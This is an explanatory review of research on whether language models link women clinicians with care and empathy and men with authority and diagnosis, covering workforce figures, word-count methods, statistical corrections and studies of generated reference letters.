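# How language models associate gender with care, empathy and authority when they describe clinicians

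## Care, authority and gender in medicine

Large language models are programs that produce text, and people use them to write about doctors and nurses in references, biographies, stories and teaching material. Researchers have asked whether that text changes with the gender of the person in it. Two invented sentences illustrate the kind of change they look for:

- Dr. Anna Keller is a compassionate physician who takes time to listen to her patients.
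- Dr. Thomas Keller is a leading physician whose colleagues trust his diagnoses.

Either sentence would be unremarkable alone, but the claim under study is that, across many such sentences, language models link women in medicine with care and empathy, and men with authority, medical knowledge and diagnosis.

Some of the evidence concerns how a clinician's description affects the gender a model assigns, rather than how gender affects the description. In *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) had four models write short stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses. When the request called the doctor or surgeon "unempathetic" or "arrogant", fewer than 12% of the stories used "she". Words such as "senior" and "chief" lowered the share of women among doctors in three of the four models. A model could show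 no bias on this kind of test and still write more warmly about female clinicians than male ones, so the two effects need separate tests.

### How a model learns which words go together

A language model learns from very large collections of human writing. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in that writing, predictions that fit this pattern are right more often, so training strengthens them without anyone having to enter a rule that nurses are women.

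The principle is easier to see in word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that gives every word a list of numbers, like a position on a map. Words that occur in similar contexts are placed close together. In a biology textbook, for example, "frog" might lie nearer to "amphibian" than to "mammal" (Gorth, Magee and colleagues, 2021, *Gender Disparity in Evaluation of Internal Medicine Clerkship Performance*). Words acquire gender associations in the same way. *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues with first showing, in 2016, that "programmer" lay closer to men than to women. It adds that models often amplify the stereotypes in their training text as well as reflecting them.

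Training after this first stage can change the pattern unevenly. *More of the Same* (2025) reports that models now portray workers as women more often than they used to, but the words that distinguish these women from the men remain stereotyped.

### Associations, stereotypes and decisions

A clinician is a doctor, surgeon, nurse or other professional who treats or cares for patients. Communal words express warmth and concern for others, such as "caring", "empathetic" and "helpful". Agentic words express drive, competence and leadership, such as "confident", "leader" and "excellent". Social psychologists used both labels to describe a cultural stereotype that associates men with leadership and women with relationships. A gender cue is anything that indicates a person's gender to the model, such as a name, a pronoun or a label like "female surgeon".

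A word is associated with a gender when it appears more often with that gender than with the other, whatever the cause. A stereotype is a belief about a group that people apply to its members regardless of what each individual is like. If a set of stories has more female than male pediatricians, it contains an association, which the workforce alone could explain because most American pediatricians are women. A text that describes a surgeon as gentle with no evidence except her first name follows a stereotype.

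A decision is discriminatory when a person or a piece of software gives someone a worse outcome because of gender. Researchers call the resulting loss of posts or promotions an allocational harm. In *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations*, Liu, Dubosh and colleagues (2022) give this harm as their reason for studying the language of feedback in medicine, since supervisors' comments influence residency places and later promotions. Discriminatory decisions need separate evidence from gendered language, because a model may write "compassionate" more often for women and still rank two equally qualified clinicians equally. It could also rank them unfairly while describing them in similar terms.

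### Women's share of the workforce and of senior posts

A model that writes "she" for nine in ten nurses comes close to the American workforce, but the same share for surgeons would be far above the actual share of women. Whether the workforce is the right baseline is disputed, but the comparison needs real figures. Menz and colleagues used US Census data for 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex* gives more recent shares, for 2025.

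| Occupation | Women in 2022, US Census data in Menz and colleagues | Women in 2025, Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 39% | 41.7% ("other physicians") |
| Surgeons | 18% | 25.9% |
| Nurses | 88% | 87.3% (registered nurses) |

The columns measure change only roughly, because the Bureau's "other physicians" leaves out surgeons, radiologists and emergency physicians, and its figure for surgeons is an estimate for an occupation of only about 73,000 people. *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), covers over a million active physicians and reports that 39.2% were women in 2025. The share ranged from 67.2% in pediatrics to 7.0% in orthopedic surgery.

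Younger doctors are more often women. In the United States, women are now a slight majority of residents and fellows (doctors in specialty training) who graduated from US medical schools, according to the accrediting body ACGME (2026). In the United Kingdom, women now outnumber men across the whole profession, as the medical regulator, the GMC, announced in *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK*. *UK has more women doctors than men for first time* (Soteriou, 2025) gives the count as 164,440 women and 164,195 men. Women are still a minority in surgery there too, at fewer than 17% of surgeons, according to the newspaper The Peninsula.

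Women are less well represented in senior posts. In American academic medicine in 2023–24, they held 45% of full-time faculty posts but were 34% of division chiefs, 27% of medical school deans and 25% of department chairs, according to the AAMC's *The State of Women in Academic Medicine 2023-2024*. The full report also puts women at 29% of full professors and 27% of health system leaders, as shown in the AAMC summary chart. Worldwide, women were 67.2% of health and care workers in 2020, according to the WHO's *Health workforce*. An earlier WHO study, quoted in BusinessWorld's *WHO finds broad gender disparities in health care top management*, put women at 70% of the workforce and 25% of senior roles.

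A text that makes most department chairs men is consistent with the facts in 2024. But "authority" can also include medical and health services managers, a much broader group than deans and chairs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 75.3% of these managers in the United States were women in 2025, so a model that assumes the manager of a clinic is a man does not reflect the workforce.

### What people write about clinicians

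Since models learn from human writing, it matters whether people describe clinicians in the way the claim predicts. The best evidence of this is in letters of recommendation and written evaluations, where one member of the profession describes another. Most of these documents are confidential and probably form little of any model's training text, so they are only indirect evidence of where a model learned a phrase.

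Most earlier studies of medical school faculty found the expected split, with communal words for women and agentic ones for men, according to the review of the field in *Examining Gender-Based Differences in Quantitative Ratings and Narrative Comments in Faculty Assessments*, by Hane, Lee and colleagues. The studies below only partly fit this pattern.

*Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* (Feldman, Papageorge and colleagues, 2023) examined a field in which few women work. The study used software to count terms from a prepared library in 1,707 letters for 553 people who applied to one heart and chest surgery program between 2015 and 2020. Letter writers used "care", "compassion" and "sympathetic" more often for women, as the stereotype predicts. They also used more words for leadership, mastery, ability and scholarship for women, which the stereotype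 does not predict, and more words for humility, professionalism and integrity for men. Overall scores differed little between women and men. In letters written by men, agency averaged 3.8 for women applicants and 3.6 for men, and communality averaged 3.1 for women and 3.0 for men.

Several of these word differences are statistically weak. Feldman and colleagues tested a long list of terms at the 5% threshold and described no correction for the number of tests, so a few differences would appear by chance. The results for "care" (p = 0.04) and "compassion" (p = 0.05) are close to the threshold. The study also reported that letters were longer for men (518 words) than for women (492). But there were three times as many letters for men, so the reported overall average of 498 words is possible only if those two figures are swapped.

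Medical students' evaluations include scores as well as comments. Gorth and colleagues analyzed 2,589 evaluations of 277 students on an internal medicine clerkship, a hospital placement in the third year of medical school. They built word embeddings from the comments 1,000 times and each time listed the 50 words nearest to each pronoun. "Wonderful", "eager", "helpful", "team" and "professional" were nearer to "she" or "her", while "skills", "plan", "presentation", "performance" and "fund" (probably from "fund of knowledge") were nearer to "he" or "his". Gorth and colleagues interpreted the men's words as agentic and the women's as describing personality. Calling the men's words agentic is generous, because they also included "improve" and "notes", neither of which is praise for drive or command. "Professional" was also associated with women here but with men in the cardiothoracic letters.

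The evaluators also scored women higher on five of eight aspects of clinical work, including compassion. Some of the warmer language may therefore reflect what the evaluators thought they had seen, but the same evaluators supplied both the scores and the comments, so neither is an independent check on the other. The clerkship data come closest to supporting the claim in the ratings for knowledge. Women and men did equally well on the written examination, and evaluators gave them equal average ratings for knowledge. Yet when Gorth and colleagues fitted a line relating the two measures, the line for women was lower, so a woman could expect a slightly lower knowledge rating than a man with the same examination score.

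Liu and colleagues studied 3,162 assessments of medical students from several American institutions, each based on a single emergency department shift. Communal words such as "kind" and "caring" appeared in 4.87% of comments on women and 4.07% of those on men, and agentic adjectives appeared in 1.72% and 1.75%. Neither difference was significant. Words such as "families", "babies" and "kids" appeared in 18.4% of comments on women and 8.26% of those on men, a difference that remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Some of those comments described clinical work, such as dealing with patients' relatives or with sick children.

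Liu and colleagues also ran a test that needs no word list. They removed names and pronouns from the comments, trained a small language model called BERT to predict each student's score from the remaining text, and examined its errors. If supervisors wrote less favorably about women than about men of equal standing, women's real scores would tend to exceed the predictions. The researchers found no such pattern (p = 0.517). However, the comments averaged only 28 words, and BERT predicted the right score just 46% of the time, compared with about 51% for human readers, so the test could have missed a small bias.

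In a June 2025 study, Hane and colleagues analyzed comments that trainees wrote about their teachers in 2,164 assessments of 384 faculty members at the University of Minnesota. Trainees used 17% fewer words for agency and ability when the teacher was a woman (95% confidence interval, 10% to 23% fewer). Communal words showed no overall difference, so the results support only the half of the predicted pattern that concerns authority and knowledge. Two features of the analysis weaken this finding about agency and ability. First, the word list included "operate", "surgical skill" and "perform procedure", and the main comparison accounted for the gender of trainee and teacher but not for specialty, so a surplus of men in procedural specialties could produce some of the gap. Second, the list left out "excellent" and "leader", which Hane and colleagues put in a separate group of standout words that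 showed no gender difference, so results evidently can depend on how researchers sort and count words.

Other collections of letters show little or no gender difference. *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative* (Miller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) examined 822 emergency medicine letters and found gender differences in two of 16 word categories. Letters for women used slightly more social words and more ability words. The use of communal and agentic words did not differ by gender.

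In the most recent study, *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026) analyzed 431 letters that neurologists wrote for applicants to one New York residency program in 2021–22. They expected the familiar pattern but found no significant difference between women and men overall. The small, non-significant differences had no consistent direction: assistant professors used somewhat more agentic words for women, and full professors used somewhat more communal words for men. The one exception was that professors used explicitly gendered words, such as "gentleman" and "husband", about twice as often for men.

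It is unclear why the results differ. Miller and colleagues suspect the format matters, since the emergency medicine letter has a 250-word limit and detailed instructions. But the neurology letters were free-form, and they showed no gap either. Rana and colleagues point to the growing number of women in neurology, and Feldman and colleagues suggest that specialties with more women write about them more evenly. The Minnesota comments don't fit this explanation well, because the gap in agency and ability words appeared even though 49% of the teachers were women and the largest share of assessments came from family medicine. Nearly all of these studies cover a single program or school, so chance and local habit may explain much of the disagreement.

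It is also unclear how much these words disadvantage anyone. In the emergency medicine letters, social and ability words were the two categories that differed by gender, but neither was significantly linked to interview invitations once Miller and colleagues adjusted for the other categories. Standout words were, but women and men received those equally often. In the Minnesota comments, teachers of both genders who received more communal words had higher overall teaching ratings. Ratings as a role model rose with the number of communal words for men but were unrelated to it for women, which would mean that trainees gave men credit for kindness and took it for granted in women. Hane and colleagues report that difference as significant, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

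## Counting care, empathy and management words

A term list is a fixed set of words that researchers take to stand for one idea, such as caregiving, and count in a text. Much of the evidence that models write more warmly about women consists of such counts, so it depends on who chose the words and on what the words mean in context. For example, Hane and colleagues left "excellent" and "leader" out of their list for agency and ability, but Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) included them in the agentic list they applied to ChatGPT's letters for imaginary applicants in orthopedic surgery, in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*.

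### How researchers build a list

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited studies of bias. Seven of the studies took words from the texts they were analyzing, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Some relied on the researchers' own judgment, and two paid crowd workers to supply or rate words.

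Building a word list from theory takes the most work. In *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) began with 341 words that earlier researchers had used to measure traits such as sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness. They chose the relevant sense of each word, so that "warm" referred to friendliness rather than temperature. Then they asked 201 people to describe social groups in their own words, and found that the starting lists covered only 20% of the answers. The lists included "thief", for example, but not "robber". Adding related words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, produced 14,449 words in 28 lists. These covered 77% of the same answers and 84% of the answers in a later study.

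Nicolas and Bai then checked that words within a list were closer in meaning to each other than to words in other lists, and that scores from the lists agreed with people's ratings. They also report that people rate doctors and nurses about equally high on warmth and competence when given scales, but mention warmth more for nurses and competence more for doctors when using their own words. So if a set of texts has a higher share of women among its nurses than among its doctors, a count of warm words will differ by gender even if the model describes female and male nurses identically.

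In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) took agentic and communal words from a systematic review of letters for medical residencies. They made two more lists, "include" and "avoid", from published advice on writing letters without gender bias. The "avoid" list contains "helpful" and "hardworking". A high score on it therefore reflects an earlier judgment that these words don't help an applicant, which is separate from whether women receive them more often.

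Kaplan and colleagues counted the words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the share of a text's words that appear in each of its lists. Up to eight human judges built many of LIWC's own lists in several stages. In *The big two dictionaries* (2019), Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues used the same approach to make lists for agency and communion. Nicolas and Bai object that those two lists cover only the high end of each trait, so they would include "friendly" but not "unfriendly".

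Language models can also draft the list of terms to count. In a study of patients, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), two models searched care records for phrases about health, appearance and other themes. Rickman then removed the irrelevant phrases by hand.

Researchers can also draw the words from the texts instead of starting with a list. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, tested thousands of words from 283,973 student reviews of computer science professors. They found that "caring" and "kind" were associated with women and "knowledgeable" and "brilliant" with men, which broadly fits the claim about clinicians. But they also found that "rude" and "disorganized" were associated with women and "arrogant" with men, which a list of compliments would have missed.

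### Six groups of words

The claim about clinicians involves at least six ideas, which the usual word lists divide up differently. The words in the middle column below are illustrations, not a validated list. The right-hand column gives sample words from the lists that Mao and colleagues used.

| Group | Illustrative words | Nearest existing lists |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiving | caring, comforts, looks after, bedside | Avoid ("caring", "helpful") |
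| Empathy | empathetic, compassionate, listens | Communal ("empathetic", "compassionate") |
| Management | supervises, budget, staffing, runs | Insight ("organized"), Power ("executes") |
| Authority | chief, director, senior, in charge | Agentic ("leader"), Power ("captain", "superior") |
| Medical knowledge | expert, knowledgeable, evidence | Insight ("knowledgeable"), Include ("skilled") |
| Diagnosis | diagnoses, identifies, interprets | None |

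Caregiving is what a clinician does for a patient, and empathy is how the clinician responds to the patient's feelings. A nurse can change a dressing expertly without showing empathy. Management is the work of running a ward or a team, while authority is rank and the power to decide, so a senior surgeon may have great authority but no staff to manage.

The existing lists also overlap. "Accomplished" is a sample word for three of the lists that Mao and colleagues used (achievement, include and positive tone), so each use raises all three scores. "Assertive" is on LIWC's list for social behavior, which Kaplan and colleagues expected to score higher for women, but Nicolas and Bai count it toward competence. The most misleading label may be "clout", a LIWC score meant to reflect status and power. Kaplan and colleagues predicted higher clout for women. The formula adds social words and "we" and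 subtracts "I" and negations, so a researcher who used it to measure authority could report the opposite of what the text contained.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted all six groups of words directly in text about clinicians. Mao and colleagues come closest, but none of their lists is specific to diagnosis or medical knowledge. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* lists accuracy scores, probability indices and shares of representation as the measures in its field, but not word counts.

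### From counts to a comparison

LIWC gives percentages: eight achievement words in an 80-word text score 10%. Words for care or empathy are much rarer than that, so a rate per 1,000 words is easier to read. In the letters that Mao and colleagues generated, communal words made up just under 0.9% of the text, or fewer than three words in a letter of about 300. Three formulas cover most comparisons:

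- Rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × hits ÷ total words
- Odds ratio = (hits ÷ other words, for women) ÷ (hits ÷ other words, for men)
- Paired difference = rate in the woman's text − rate in the man's text, averaged over all pairs

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means the words are more common in text about women. The paired difference requires counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender cue.

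Suppose a model writes 20,000 words about women clinicians and 20,000 about men clinicians, using 180 care terms for the women and 120 for the men. The rates are 9 and 6 care terms per 1,000 words. The odds ratio is (180 ÷ 19,820) ÷ (120 ÷ 19,880), or about 1.50. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.19 to 1.90, which looks like a clear difference.

Now suppose someone reads all 300 hits and finds that 60 in the women's texts and 15 in the men's are part of "intensive care" or "health care". Removing these leaves 120 and 105 hits, or 6.0 and 5.25 per 1,000. The odds ratio falls to 1.14, and its confidence interval now runs from 0.88 to 1.49, so chance could easily explain the remaining difference. False hits can also hide a difference. If each set had contained 60 false hits, the corrected counts would have been 120 and 60, and the odds ratio would have risen to about 2.

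The false hits may still be worth reporting. If the model placed more of the women in intensive care units, it treated the genders differently in its choice of setting rather than in warmth. Rickman makes this distinction for patients, between inclusion bias (which topics a text brings up) and linguistic bias (which words it uses for the same topic).

The confidence intervals above are also too narrow if hits cluster, because they were calculated as if every word were independent. For example, a letter that repeats "care" in four successive sentences adds four hits that are not independent. Using the paired differences avoids this problem because each pair counts as one observation. Suppose the 40,000 words came from 100 pairs of 200-word texts, and the differences had a standard deviation of 10 per 1,000, or two words per text. The standard error of the average difference would then be 10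 ÷ √100, or 1 per 1,000. The uncorrected difference of 3 would be three standard errors from zero, and the corrected difference of 0.75 would be less than one standard error from zero. Pairing also cancels out differences between prompts, such as a hospice prompt producing more care words than a laboratory prompt, whoever the clinician is.

Rickman compared total counts and also fitted a regression that accounted for which document each count came from, and accepted a word only if it differed significantly in both analyses.

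### Ambiguous words

Researchers can read every match when there are a few hundred, but not when there are a million, so they need rules for which ones to count. Simple rules fail in predictable ways on medical language.

"Management" may mean treating a condition or running a department. The object usually shows which meaning applies. Managing pain, diabetes or symptoms is treatment, while managing staff, budgets or wards is administration. "Care" occurs in fixed phrases such as "intensive care", "primary care" and "care plan", which a program can delete before counting. "Patient" can be an adjective describing a virtue, but in writing about clinicians it will nearly always be the noun. Software that labels parts of speech can separate the two, or the word list can use "patience" instead.

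Negation is harder to handle because a simple count scores "not empathetic" as empathy. A rule that reverses any match soon after "not" fixes this case, but it wrongly reverses "empathetic" in "not only empathetic but also decisive". It also misses "lacks empathy", which doesn't contain "not".

Choosing word senses when building a list, as Nicolas and Bai did, keeps out unsuitable synonyms. The count still includes unintended senses of the listed words, such as "warm" in "a warm room", so it matters which words produce the hits. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, a guide to building lists, warns that a few words often account for most of a list's score, and recommends looking at the average for each word. If 150 of 180 caregiving hits are the word "care", the result mostly reflects one ambiguous word, however long the list is.

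Diagnosis words raise a different problem, because the word can have its ordinary meaning and still describe the wrong person. A doctor may make a diagnosis or receive one. Counting cannot resolve this, and the remedy is to record who does what in each sentence, as in these invented examples:

| Sentence | Who acts | Who or what it affects | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Keller diagnosed the patient's lupus. | Dr. Keller | The patient | Diagnosis |
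| Dr. Keller was diagnosed with lupus. | An unnamed clinician | Dr. Keller | None for Dr. Keller |
| Dr. Keller manages pain after surgery. | Dr. Keller | Patients | Caregiving |
| Dr. Keller manages 40 nurses. | Dr. Keller | Nurses | Management |
| The head nurse manages Dr. Keller's clinic. | The head nurse | The clinic | Management, for the nurse |
| Colleagues do not find Dr. Keller empathetic. | Colleagues | Dr. Keller | Empathy, negated |

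In a simple count, Dr. Keller would get two diagnosis words, three management words and one empathy word. The coded version has one diagnosis, one act of management, one act of caregiving and a lack of empathy.

People who do this coding should not know the clinician's gender, or their own expectations may influence the codes. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral placeholders prevents most of this. Software should also be checked for gender bias. Rickman tested three programs that rate how positive a text is, and dropped one that gave different scores to otherwise identical records of men and women. A language model that sorts sentences into the six groups could have the same fault, and running it on gender-swapped copies of a text would reveal this before it affected the results.

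### Testing many lists at once

Researchers usually call a difference significant when a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. Testing one word list therefore carries a 5% risk of a false alarm. With six independent lists, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, and with 30 lists it is 79%. Real lists share words, so the exact figures differ, but the risk still grows with every list.

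Mao and colleagues compared 30 pairs of letters on 32 measures, two of which counted male and female words to confirm that the prompts had worked. Three of the other 30 measures differed at the 5% level: auxiliary verbs such as "can" (p = 0.045), communication words (p = 0.047) and personal pronouns (p = 0.005). Chance alone would produce one or two. When they repeated the test with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, none of the three differences recurred, and a new one appeared in prosocial words such as "collegial" (p = 0.003).

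The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so for 30 tests the threshold is 0.0017. None of these four p-values falls below that. Mao and colleagues reported no correction, and their conclusion that the letters contain "systematic" differences is stronger than these p-values support. But a test on 30 pairs can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so smaller ones may exist.

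Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, at the cost of missing real differences. Kaplan and colleagues chose the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a study reports as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold, 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. Here are invented results for the six groups:

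| Group | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Caregiving | 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.0083 |
| Authority | 0.021 | 0.0250 | 0.0083 |
| Diagnosis | 0.030 | 0.0333 | 0.0083 |
| Management | 0.200 | 0.0417 | 0.0083 |
| Medical knowledge | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0083 |

Four groups pass under Benjamini-Hochberg and only empathy passes under Bonferroni. The four significant results of Mao and colleagues would fail either way.

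A strict correction misses fewer real differences when there is plenty of text. Chang and McKeown applied a Bonferroni correction across thousands of words and still found more than 200 associated with a gender, because they had nearly a million sentences. No correction helps if researchers try several versions of a word list and report only the one that gave a significant result. Kaplan and colleagues guarded against this by publishing their hypotheses in advance, including which gender they expected to score higher on each list.

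### Criticism of word-based measures

Antoniak and Mimno showed how much results can depend on the choice of words. They took several lists of female words from published studies and used word embeddings to measure how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words. The results were consistent across lists in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography. A scholar asking whether reviewers treat women more harshly in one genre than in the other could reach different conclusions depending on which list they used.

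Some lists also contained the bias they were meant to detect. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees a link with women. Another, for unpleasantness, included "cancer", which may be more common in text about some groups for medical reasons. The second problem is especially relevant to writing about doctors.

Other critics have focused on embeddings. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) cites findings from 2020 that a bias score can change size, and even direction, with the capitalization of the words or the choice of gendered pair, such as "he" and "she". *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which tried to reproduce Antoniak and Mimno's work, lists how words are paired and how similar they are in meaning as further suspected causes of instability. Simple counts avoid some of these problems because they don't pair words and can ignore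 capitalization, but their results can still depend on which words are chosen.

Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, complain that the people who have evaluated LIWC are almost all its creators and supporters. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as the most extensively validated program of its kind. Both statements can be true, but neither establishes that LIWC's word lists work on text that language models write about clinicians.

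Antoniak and Mimno consider word lists useful and probably unavoidable, but they ask researchers to trace where a list came from, publish it in full and repeat the analysis with other lists for the same idea. For studies of how models describe clinicians, a reasonable minimum would be to report whether a gender gap in "communal" words remains when a second team's list replaces the first.

A more basic objection is that a bias score from a short test may reveal little about ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial tests, such as asking whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary, with three realistic tasks (writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for learners of English). It scored seven models on how strongly each linked occupations with genders. Among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle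 one looked least biased on every artificial test. But it was least biased in only two of nine realistic comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results.

The study tested old models and measured which gender a model gave to an occupation, not how it described people of known gender. Its criticism also applies less to word counts from full letters or biographies than to single-sentence tests. Lum and colleagues cite a study of generated recommendation letters as one of the closest to their ideal. But if stories and language exercises can give different results for the same model, a result from letters may not hold for biographies or teaching cases.

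The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models tended to use "he" less and "they" more when a prompt resembled a familiar bias test than when the test was less obvious. This evidence is preliminary and concerns pronouns, but if descriptions change in the same way, a study that openly asks for "a female surgeon" and "a male surgeon" could underestimate how differently models describe women and men in everyday writing.

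### Whole sentences instead of words

Many of these problems come from treating words in isolation. An alternative is to test whole sentences. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) introduces GEST, a test for 16 stereotypes defined with the help of five gender experts. Three are close to the claim about clinicians: that women are empathetic and caring, that men are professional and that men are leaders.

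Five professional translators wrote 4,002 sentences, such as "I am emotional", to express the stereotypes without revealing the speaker's gender. Members of the research team then judged which gender each sentence suggested, before learning which stereotype the writer intended. After this check and the removal of sentences not in the first person, 3,565 remained, including 256 for empathy and caring.

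To score an English model, GEST presents each sentence as a quotation and divides the probability that "he" said it by the probability that "she" did. It averages this ratio separately over the sentences for male and female stereotypes, then divides the male average by the female one. If "he" is on average three times as probable as "she" for the male stereotypes and 1.5 times as probable for the female ones, the score is 2. A score of 1 means the stereotype made no difference. Dividing one average by the other keeps a general preference for "he" from being counted as a stereotype.

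All 33 English models that Pikuliak and colleagues tested scored above 1, and larger models usually scored higher. Training models to follow instructions increased the scores, although the researchers did not test the models as chatbots. Sentences about leadership and professionalism had the strongest association with men. In *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) tested 12 newer models with a larger set of prompts and still found that stereotypical reasoning was a consistent weakness, though the models did relatively well on decision-making tasks.

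Testing whole sentences requires no special rules for "not empathetic" or "intensive care", because the model processes each phrase in context. But GEST measures which gender a model assigns to a given description, so a high score cannot show that the model would call Dr. Anna Keller compassionate more often than Dr. Thomas Keller. The translators also wrote their sentences to fit stereotypes, so the test does not measure how often such sentences occur in ordinary output. None of the 16 stereotypes concerns medical knowledge or diagnosis, so a version for clinicians would need new sentences for both, such as "I recognized the rash before the test results came back."

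## The words models use for women and men in medicine

The most direct way to test the claim about clinicians is to tell a model a clinician's gender, ask for a text and count the words it uses. Few researchers have done this. The studies people usually cite are from 2023 and 2024, and most of their texts describe students, researchers or people with Wikipedia pages, not doctors or nurses.

### Early studies, 2023–2024

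The best-known example comes from Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students, Kelly and Joseph. ChatGPT called Kelly a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph a "natural leader".

Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 120 letters from prompts that gave little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. They counted words from nine groups and divided the odds for men by the odds for women, so a ratio above 1 means the words were more common in letters for men. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.07 for leadership words, 0.91 for communal words and 1.00 for professional words. The first three ratios fit the stereotype, but Wan and colleagues reported no confidence intervals for these figures and treated this part of the study as preliminary.

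Their main experiment used Wikipedia biographies. They swapped names and pronouns to make male and female versions, then asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early model from Stanford University, to write letters based on them. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca 4,228. A separate program labeled each sentence as agentic or communal. Both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men (t = 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca). A t value grows with the number of letters, so it can be high even when the gap is modest. If half of the letters were for each gender, both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small.

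Some of the gap came from sentences that the biographies did not support. In ChatGPT's letters for women, these sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole, which suggests that the model relied on stereotypes to fill in missing details. But the words that differed most between the genders included "actor", "actress" and "beauty", so the biographies evidently included many performers, and the result may not apply to surgeons. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters* reported that the output "discriminates against women", which goes further than the study, because Wan and colleagues measured wording and nobody used the letters to make a decision.

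The labeling program was also inaccurate. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, found that it classified only 66% of their test sentences correctly. Random errors usually make a difference look smaller, so the true gap may have been larger, unless the words "he" and "she" themselves affected the program's labels. With a more accurate program, they again found gender gaps in biographies, professor reviews and reference letters written by three models of the period.

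In the summer of 2023, research assistants working with Kaplan and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 to generate 1,400 letters for purposes common in academic medicine, such as research posts and awards, although none of the prompts mentioned a doctor. They generated 1,200 of the letters by using each of six prompts with 100 popular men's names and 100 popular women's names. The table shows the differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

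| Purpose of the letter | Communal or "avoid" words | Agentic words |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | More for women | No difference |
| Research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference |
| Early career award | No difference | More for men |
| Outstanding biological scientist award | More for women | More for women |
| Kind colleague award | More for women | More for men |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More for women | More for women |

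Women received more communal words, or more words from the "avoid" list, on four of the six prompts, and they did not receive significantly fewer on any prompt. Whether women or men received more agentic words depended on the prompt, and the result reversed when Kaplan and colleagues replaced a short award prompt with a longer one. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites the study as showing that men received more agentic words, but they did so on only two prompts.

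The most consistent effect was that text about women scored higher on clout, the LIWC measure of status and power. Kaplan and colleagues class this effect as strong, meaning above 0.6 standard deviations, and attribute it to a paternalistic tone in writing about women.

A simpler explanation is that the women's letters may have used more pronouns. Social words raise the clout score, and women scored higher on clout for exactly the five prompts on which their letters contained more "social referents". LIWC probably counts "he" and "she" as social referents, since that category made up more than 10% of the words in the letters that Mao and colleagues later generated, far more than "friend" and "family" could account for. If so, a letter that repeats "she" instead of the applicant's name will score higher on clout regardless of what it says about her standing.

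The remaining 200 letters were for an early career award, half for "Mary" and half for "James". On the same prompt, letters for the 100 women's names had contained fewer agentic words than letters for the 100 men's names. But the letters for Mary contained more agentic and more communal words than those for James. A single pair of names can therefore give the opposite result from a larger sample, which is a serious problem for studies that use only one pair.

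The claim that models call female doctors "patient" and male doctors "professional" or "excellent" comes from *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024). It is based on a single example, in which a model chose ten words from a fixed English list to describe Joseph, a 20-year-old male doctor, and ten to describe Ashley, a female doctor of the same age. Ashley's words included "patient", "empathetic" and "loving", while Joseph's included "knowledgeable", "intelligent" and "skilled". But the model chose "professional" for both doctors and "compassionate" only for Joseph. It could not have chosen "excellent" for either, because the word was not on the list.

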